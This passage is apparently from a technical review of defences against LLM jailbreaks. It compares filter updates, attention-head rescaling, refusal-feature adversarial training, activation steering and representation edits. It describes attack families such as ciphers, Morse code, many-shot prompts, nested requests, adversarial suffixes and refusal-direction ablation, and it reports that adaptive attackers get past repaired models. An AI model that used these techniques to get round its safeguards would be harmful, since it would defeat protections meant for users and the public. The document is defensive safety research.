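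All five defences refused more harmless prompts than before, but the increase was very small for the fine-tuned filter. The researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their original rate, so it did not stop attacks simply by blocking more of everything. However, the harmless prompts came from a version of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, that excluded inappropriate content. The filter had also trained on prompts from the same collection. The test therefore provides little evidence about refusals of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, such as an innocent message in Morse code.

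### How new the new attacks were

Every out-of-distribution attack was a variant of a strategy that the developer had already seen:

| Strategy | Version the developer saw | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | Refines a prompt until it works | Also translates, misspells or garbles words |
| Nested request | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
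| Changed rules | Asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Also asks the model to open with agreement |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
| Gradual conversation | Approaches the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or character codes | Uses Morse code |

Some of the changes had already appeared in other strategies. The nested requests the developer saw could contain translated and misspelled words, and the cipher examples contained encoded text. Since few ordinary prompts are encoded, a filter that learned to flag all encoded text would probably stop both the Morse code and the encoded conversations.

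The experiment therefore shows that a repair can cover new requests and new attacks from the same family. This is strong evidence against completely isolated failures, at least for a filter that trains on many generated variants. But the experiment doesn't test attacks from a different family, for which a flat boundary and separate weak regions lead to different predictions. A stricter test would leave a whole strategy out of the filter's training data, as *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does by putting every example of one type of jailbreak in the test set.

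### Six updates to a filter in use

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a 1.7-billion-parameter commercial filter from the Chinese company Sangfor whose updates come close to this stricter test. When staff confirm that a new threat is getting through, they supply at least 30 examples, from which language models generate about 4,000 training prompts. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, about two of them human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. In two months, the system resolved 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

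Ming and colleagues tested every version of the filter on six threats, including those it had not yet been updated for. Three were disguises and three were harmful topics missing from its earlier training. They scored each version by *F*₁:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*R* is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags, and *P* is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. A perfect filter scores 100% on both.

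| Threat, in order of update | Original filter | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

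A threat's own update raised its score by 11 to 74 points, while updates for other threats raised it by 3 to 11. Each repair therefore covered roughly one patch region, in Majumdar and Chavan's sense, and helped only a little elsewhere. Repairs extended further within a family of attacks. The update for mathematical notation raised the score on a published attack of the same kind from 77.3 to 92.4, even though that attack was not in the training data.

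The comparison probably understates how much fixing one failure prevents others. The list includes only threats that got past the filter in use at the time, so it leaves out any family of threats that an earlier update had already blocked.

Earlier repairs also lasted. The score for classical Chinese stayed above 95 through five later updates, probably because the company retrains the filter from its base model each time on all the examples collected so far.

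For disguised requests, Ming and colleagues put both harmful and harmless requests into the new form so that the filter would not treat the form itself as a sign of harm. The update cut the share of harmless role-play prompts flagged from 66.9% to 1.7%, and the filter caught slightly more of the harmful ones. Its separation of harmful from harmless prompts, measured by the signal-detection statistic *d′*, rose from about 1.5 to 4.1. Peng and colleagues instead trained on ordinary harmless prompts, which would not stop a filter from learning to reject an entire form.

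### Training without any jailbreaks

A different repair generalized much more widely. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, left the weights of five chat models unchanged and adjusted how strongly some of their attention heads (units within the attention step) affect the residual stream. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each selected head, the method multiplies the output *o* by a positive number *α*:

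*o*′ = *αo*,  with *α* = exp[*λ* tanh(*q*ᵀ*w*/√*d* + *b*)]

Here *q* is the head's query, a vector of length *d* that determines which tokens the head attends to, while *w* and *b* are learned. With *λ* = log 5, the method can scale an output by a factor between 1/5 and 5. Training simultaneously determines the factors and which 20% of heads to adjust. At run time, the method makes these adjustments only while the model processes the prompt.

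The main version trained on 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. The harmful prompts were five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people, and five adversarial suffixes. On 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine types of attack, the five models rejected an average of 96.58%, up from 71.2% before the repair.

Obidov and colleagues then repeated the training with only one kind of harmful prompt at a time. Plain requests alone, with no jailbreaks in the training data, gave an average rejection rate of 96.44%, practically the same as all three kinds together. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that still got past refusal, averaged over the five models:

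| Attack tested | No repair | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Human-written jailbreak | 42.8% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial suffix | 30.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Rewriting by another model | 51.1% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| All nine types | 28.8% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

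Training on plain requests can't have taught the models to recognize any disguise. They already refused about 90% of these requests, so the training seems to have strengthened an existing response that many attacks weaken. This supports a shared mechanism, as does the finding that one suffix can work on many unrelated requests.

If the boundary is flat, the attacks that pushed furthest across it before a repair should be the ones that survive. The results also fit this prediction. After training on plain requests, the nine types of attack ranked almost the same by success rate as before, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But training on human-written jailbreaks largely removed this order. It was especially effective against prompts rewritten by another model, which are also readable text. Their success rate fell to 1.5%, compared with 7.7% after training on suffixes. Resemblance to the training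 examples therefore matters too, although much less than it did for Sangfor's filter.

A lower refusal threshold can't explain most of the improvement. Under the signal-detection formulas, lowering the threshold enough to reject 96.4% of attacks would have raised over-refusal on XSTest from 8.6% to about 45%, but it rose only to 10.3%. By contrast, models given ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set of 30 examples rejected 96.1% of the attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless prompts. XSTest contains plain questions with alarming words, so it doesn't measure how the repaired models treat harmless role-play or fiction.

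The nine types of attack are also less varied than they seem, because six of them use automated search to find strings of tokens and arguably form one family. Sangfor's threats were more diverse, and half concerned new harmful content that its filter had never learned to recognize. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A chat model also starts with a refusal response that training can strengthen, while a small filter has to learn more from its examples.

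### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In a fixed evaluation, researchers create the attacks once, usually against the unprotected model, and then replay them against the repaired one. This tests whether the repair stops known prompts and others like them, but not whether an attacker could find new prompts that work, because no one has searched for them. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker searches again with access to the repaired system.

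Obidov and colleagues did both for two of their attacks. They used the method trained on plain requests, and the table again shows the average share of harmful prompts that got past refusal:

| Attack | No repair | Repaired, fixed attacks | Repaired, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Rewriting by another model | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

The repair still helped, but adaptive attacks succeeded two and a half to three times as often as fixed ones. The result for Llama 3.1 8B was much worse than the average. Rewriting attacks on that model succeeded 28.5% of the time before the repair. After it, they succeeded 1.7% of the time in the fixed test and 21.7% in the adaptive one. The 7-point improvement in the adaptive test has a standard error of about 4 points, so the repair may have given this model little protection against an attacker who adapts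 to it.

Peng and colleagues chose their new variants to imitate adaptation, but no attacker in their experiment responded to the updated filter. They warn that attackers who know how a filter is updated might design strategies to exploit that. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that automated search could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, for filters that leading developers had deployed.

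For this reason, some evaluators measure how much work an attack takes instead of how often a fixed set succeeds. In 2025, UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The dollar cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. By this measure, a repair that leaves some jailbreak possible can still be worthwhile if it makes the next one much harder to find.

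### What developers reported in 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% rate covers only the reported technique, which is the easiest test of a repair. Anthropic published no rate for related techniques and did not say how many more harmless requests the filter blocks.

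An update to the biology filter aimed instead to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. It then rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not report attack success rates from before and after the change. Retraining can therefore greatly reduce over-refusal, but it's unclear whether this update weakened protection.

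Some failures may not have a quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a basic capability and would take a long time to fix. Peng and colleagues caution that fast updates have limited use when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. Updates work better when an attacker needs many successful answers, because the developer has time to notice and respond.

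New jailbreaks can be hard to notice. Ming and colleagues compared their system with one that updates itself when prompts look unusual. The second system never updated for either kind of misinformation, because those prompts looked like ordinary text.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that repairs to the strongest systems can also be narrow. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added measures against them, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

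## Repairs made inside the network

Developers who can change a model's weights or activations can target the weakness that many jailbreaks exploit, instead of individual examples. HARC and AttentionSwitch both did this and seemed to generalize further than the updates to Sangfor's filter, but those studies used different models and attacks. A fairer test is to train the same model on the same requests, with and without a step aimed at the model's internals.

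### Training with the refusal direction removed

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns, so that it learns to resist them. Let *x* be the activations for a harmful prompt, *δ* a disturbance that an attack adds to them, and *z* a measure of how strongly the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Training looks for the weights that give the largest value of

average over prompts of [ smallest *z*(*x* + *δ*) over all allowed *δ* ]

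The inner step finds the most damaging disturbance for each prompt, which usually requires a long search. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite that disturbance.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) present ReFAT, which applies directional ablation during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. They assume that the worst disturbance is roughly the one that removes the refusal direction, so they use that one instead of searching for the worst.

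They offer three pieces of evidence for this assumption, from chat versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Four kinds of attack moved activations partly opposite to the refusal direction. Restoring the refusal component to its usual level for harmful prompts made nearly all of these attacks fail. When they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions, it was among the most damaging, at least when they took it from the last few layers.

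The last comparison is weak because nearly all random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little effect on refusal. A direction could affect refusal more than 99 of them and still have far less effect than the worst direction. The restoration experiment is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, although some suffixes in *JailbreakLens* succeeded without lowering the refusal component.

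The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 harmless but alarming prompts from XSTest. Yu and colleagues ablated the direction on harmful requests half the time, mostly in the last three-quarters of the layers. Because training changes the model's activations, they re-estimated the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The finished model runs without ablation.

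The earlier example of four signals shows how this could also protect against the loss of directions that weren't ablated in training. Ablating one of the milder prompt's four signals of 0.75 lowered their total to 2.25, below the threshold of 2.5. Training the model to refuse anyway might raise the other three signals to 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7. Once the ablation is removed and the first signal returns, suppressing any one of the four leaves at least 2.55, so the model still refuses, but an attack that suppresses two would still work.

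ReFAT takes little compute because it skips the search. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. R2D2, a method that trains on freshly made adversarial suffixes, needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes, about 1,000 times ReFAT's total. It uses most of them to test possible changes to a suffix.

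The table shows attack success rates for Mistral 7B. The second column comes from a model trained on the same requests and refusals as ReFAT, but without ablation.

| Test | No repair | Refusal examples alone | R2D2 | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 63.5% | 57.5% | 22.7% | 16.6% |
| Rewriting by another model | 69.7% | 43.4% | 39.5% | 21.8% |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 77.4% | 50.1% | 27.4% | 28.5% |
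| Templates written by people | 72.9% | 15.3% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 85.6% | 70.0% | 44.6% | 21.1% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts not answered | 7.6% | 11.6% | 20.0% | 11.6% |

Ablation during training lowered the success of every attack, compared with training on the same examples without it, and did not increase over-refusal on XSTest. The other two models gave similar results. Averaged over the four prompt-based attacks, the success rate in Gemma was 26.5% with refusal examples alone and 9.2% with ReFAT. In Llama, the rates were 16.5% and 7.8%. Two methods that search for harmful disturbances, and need more compute, were slightly better than ReFAT at stopping suffix attacks in Llama but worse at stopping rewritten prompts.

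General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU fell by at most 0.7 points, and scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, fell by at most 0.26. The low over-refusal is less certain because the training data included prompts from XSTest. The models might refuse other kinds of harmless prompts more often.

Some suffixes still worked on the repaired Llama model, often by getting it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction misses these cases because they estimated it from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using more varied instructions.

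### Renewing the attacks as training proceeds

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) is a form of dynamic adversarial fine-tuning, in which the attacks change along with the model. The model that answered nearly every past-tense request in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests was trained this way. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model to examine how it changes a model.

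The training used a pool of 180 attacks. Each training step improved eight of them against the current model, and a fifth of the pool was reset every 50 steps. The training made harmful answers to these attacks less likely and refusals more likely, and it also included ordinary conversations. A second copy of the model was trained only on ordinary conversations.

Lan and colleagues consider three reasons why a model might become harder to jailbreak. Its refusal boundary might separate harmful requests from harmless ones better. The model might refuse more requests of all kinds. Or the mechanism that controls refusal might have moved to a different part of activation space.

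To tell these apart, they tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They replayed one fixed set of suffixes on every checkpoint and also searched for new suffixes on three of them. The last column shows how often people judged the model's answers to 60 harmless prompts to be at least partly helpful.

| Checkpoint | Fixed suffixes succeeded | New suffixes succeeded | XSTest prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered helpfully |
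|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, step 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| R2D2, step 100 | 0% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| R2D2, step 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| R2D2, step 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 86.7% |
| Conversations alone, step 500 | 57.8% | not tested | 7.6% | 100% |

The early checkpoints stopped every attack by refusing everything. As the model became more useful, the attacks began to work again.

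The signal-detection formulas suggest that most of the later change was also a shift in the threshold toward refusing more. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, the fixed suffixes give a separation *d′* of about 1.4 at both step 250 and step 500, compared with 1.2 for the model trained only on conversations, so the boundary may also have improved a little. The results look worse with new suffixes, which succeeded on 41.5% of harmful requests at step 250, while the model refused two-thirds of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

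This outcome isn't inevitable. Yu and colleagues' version of R2D2 left only 20% of XSTest prompts unanswered, but they started from a chat model and included some XSTest prompts in training.

To look for a change in the mechanism, Lan and colleagues computed differences in means at several layers and token positions. They discarded any whose ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by more than a set amount. From the rest, they chose the one that best moved harmless prompts towards harmful ones when added, and harmful prompts towards harmless ones when ablated.

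The best candidate came from layer 23 or 24 until step 100, but by step 250 it came from layer 0, the first layer. Lan and colleagues interpret this as a reorganization of the mechanism that controls refusal. But the best candidate's score fell from 1.84 to 1.13 between steps 100 and 250, mainly because adding it no longer moved harmless prompts far towards harmful ones. Directions in the later layers could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they no longer passed the test for side effects. The old control may therefore have become harder to isolate, without an equally good one forming elsewhere.

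The location of the best candidate also doesn't explain robustness. In the model trained on conversations alone, the best candidate had already moved to an early layer by step 50, yet that model remained much easier to attack. Its main directions also rotated further than R2D2's (53 degrees, compared with 43).

Refusal also did not seem to spread over more dimensions. The researchers measured the effective rank of the candidate directions, which is 1 when they are all parallel and rises as they spread out, and found that it stayed near 1.24. However, this measure covers only differences in means, so it would miss independent directions like those Wollschläger and colleagues found by training.

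Ablating the selected direction at step 500 made the model refuse more, whereas ablating a refusal direction normally makes a model refuse less. The success rate of fixed suffixes fell from 25.0% to 0.3%, while over-refusal rose from 22.8% to 36.4%. Ablating three directions in the same layer stopped every fixed suffix but raised over-refusal to 96.8%. Lan and colleagues did not search for new suffixes against the edited model, so the edit may have worked partly by disrupting suffixes made for the unedited one.

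The measurements most strongly support broader refusal. The evidence for a relocated mechanism is tentative and comes entirely from one model, with one training run of each kind.

### Editing activations around known failures

PatchBench tests repairs at a much smaller scale, by checking how they affect prompts that closely resemble a known failure. Canesse and colleagues started with 27,870 prompts from public collections, removed unsuitable ones, and gave the rest to eight open-weight models. After automatic filtering and a manual check, they kept 400 clear failures, 50 per model, in which the model had given a harmful answer that someone could act on.

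PatchBench uses the term "activation patching" for repairs that add a vector to the activations to make the model refuse, a technique better known as activation steering. In interpretability research, activation patching usually means copying activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts of the network cause a behaviour. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this when they copied attention outputs from successful attacks into failed ones.

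For each failure, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen kept the harmful aim but changed the wording, language, punctuation, capitalization or spelling. The other ten were harmless. Five of these had the same structure as the original, and five reused its most alarming words.

Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. AST adds the same refusal vector to every prompt, and CAST adds it only when a prompt's activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. AdaSteer varies the strength of the edit by prompt. AlphaSteer calculates an edit that should almost vanish on harmless prompts. The table shows results averaged over four models, and its last column is calculated from those averages using the signal-detection formulas.

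| Method | Original failures and harmful variants refused | Harmless neighbours refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.4% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| AST | 90.2% | 48.5% | 1.3 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 19.7% | 1.5 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 16.9% | 2.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 10.3% | 2.1 |

All four repairs carried over to most of the harmful variants. But AST and CAST separated harmful prompts from their harmless neighbours slightly worse than the unedited models did, so their extra refusals came from a lower threshold for refusing. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer improved the separation, but still refused at least six times as many harmless neighbours as the unedited models did.

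The ranking changed on Llama-4-Scout, a larger model with 109 billion parameters. AlphaSteer refused the largest share of harmful prompts (79.7%) but also refused 25.2% of the harmless neighbours. AST refused only 62.5% of the harmful prompts and 5.5% of the harmless ones. A method that is precise on small models may therefore not be precise on larger ones.

Tests of general ability can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the model's refusals of harmless neighbouring prompts rose by 26.3 points. AlphaSteer made Llama over-refuse mainly because of a prompt's structure, while CAST made Gemma 3 4B over-refuse more often because of alarming words.

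These results don't show how widely a repair based on a single failure would generalize. Canesse and colleagues fitted each method once per model, using about 1,500 harmful prompts for most methods, and then tested it on close variants of separate failures. Because the benchmark covers only close variants, it also can't show whether a repair would stop a different family of attacks.

The unedited models had answered every original prompt, but they refused about a third of the harmful variants. Most of these failures therefore extend to nearby wordings, which suggests that they form regions instead of isolated points, though with gaps or edges close to the original prompts.

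### Making one model's activations less like another's

The last repair, AnchorRep, aims to stop attacks that someone develops on one model and then uses on another. Wertheizer and colleagues reasoned that such attacks transfer because different models organize harmful prompts in similar ways. They measured this similarity with centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA = tr(*K*₁*K*₂) / √[tr(*K*₁*K*₁) · tr(*K*₂*K*₂)]

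Each *K* is a centred table of how similar one model's activations are for each pair of prompts. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. CKA is 1 when the two models have the same pattern of similarities and 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

The evidence for this reasoning is mixed. Within model families, suffixes transferred more often between models with similar patterns (rank correlation 0.91). Across families, greater similarity was associated with slightly less transfer (−0.34).

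AnchorRep trains a small add-on that lowers the CKA between the model and a second, frozen model (the anchor), typically on harmful prompts. The training also pulls activations towards the refusal direction and keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. Some versions also train on written refusals. The method uses only 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested it on about 2,000 suffix attacks made on 20 models. In Mistral 7B, the attack success rate, based on answers checked by people, fell from 36.0% to 1.1%. In the other four models, it fell from at most 2.9% to at most 1%, so only Mistral offered a demanding test.

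With AnchorRep, over-refusal on OR-Bench Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 22.1% to 26.2% in Mistral and changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 points in the other models. Some competing methods stopped about as many transferred attacks but damaged ordinary answers much more. Circuit Breakers, for example, made 22.1% of Mistral's answers to these harmless prompts unintelligible, while AnchorRep made none unintelligible. With AnchorRep, some answers to attacks were fluent nonsense, such as a description of an imaginary mind-reading device. The researchers counted these as failed attacks.

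Varying the weight on the CKA term in Mistral shows that pushing the models apart was not what stopped the attacks:

| Weight on the CKA term | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Training without the CKA term stopped every transferred attack but made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. The chosen weight for the term gave a much better balance, but over-refusal was worse at both higher and lower weights. Wertheizer and colleagues arrived at the final method after about 300 training runs, so the low rate of over-refusal may depend on careful tuning for each model.

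Attacks made directly on the repaired models succeeded much more often than transferred ones. Averaged over the five models, the success rate of new suffixes fell from 52% to 30%, and that of prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm fell from 41% to 15%. The rate for prompts rewritten by another model fell from 50% to 32%, but for a version of that attack that explores several rewritings at once, it fell only from 48% to 43%.

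### Mechanism or examples

Yu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that acting on a shared mechanism protects against more kinds of attack, because they compared training with and without ablation on the same data. They also tested R2D2, which trains on attack examples. In Mistral, R2D2 was much better than training on refusal examples alone at stopping suffixes and evolved prompts, both produced by automated search. But it was only slightly better against prompts rewritten by another model, and slightly worse against human-written templates. ReFAT, which uses ablation, was better than refusal examples alone against all four, without training on any attack prompts.

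Training on examples can generalize further in other models. In Llama, rewritten prompts succeeded 29.1% of the time after training on refusal examples alone, compared with 19.4% after R2D2 and 11.5% after ReFAT.

An internal repair does not automatically have this advantage. Yu et al. and Wertheizer et al. both tested the rewriting attack on Mistral 7B. ReFAT reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 22%, while AnchorRep reduced it only from 76% to 66%. The studies used different prompts and judges, but the gap is large. ReFAT trains the model to keep refusing when its main refusal signal is removed. AnchorRep's training does not remove that signal, so an attacker may still be able to suppress it.

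Increases in over-refusal are harder to compare because each study used different harmless prompts. On XSTest, ReFAT increased over-refusal in Mistral by 4 points, the same as refusal examples alone, while R2D2 increased it by 12. AnchorRep's increase was also about 4 points, but on OR-Bench Hard. PatchBench tested methods on harmless prompts written to resemble particular failures, and these methods increased refusals in Mistral by 3 to 36 points. ReFAT and AnchorRep might do worse on those prompts.

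PatchBench also shows why a repair can work on many harmful variants and still increase refusals of harmless prompts. AST does both because it strengthens refusal on every prompt. To avoid refusing more harmless prompts, a repair also has to use information about which prompts are harmful, as AlphaSteer does with activations and ReFAT does through its mixture of training examples.

That information may be missing for some attack families, such as the requests hidden in computer code that HARC struggled to stop. None of these four studies tested such requests.
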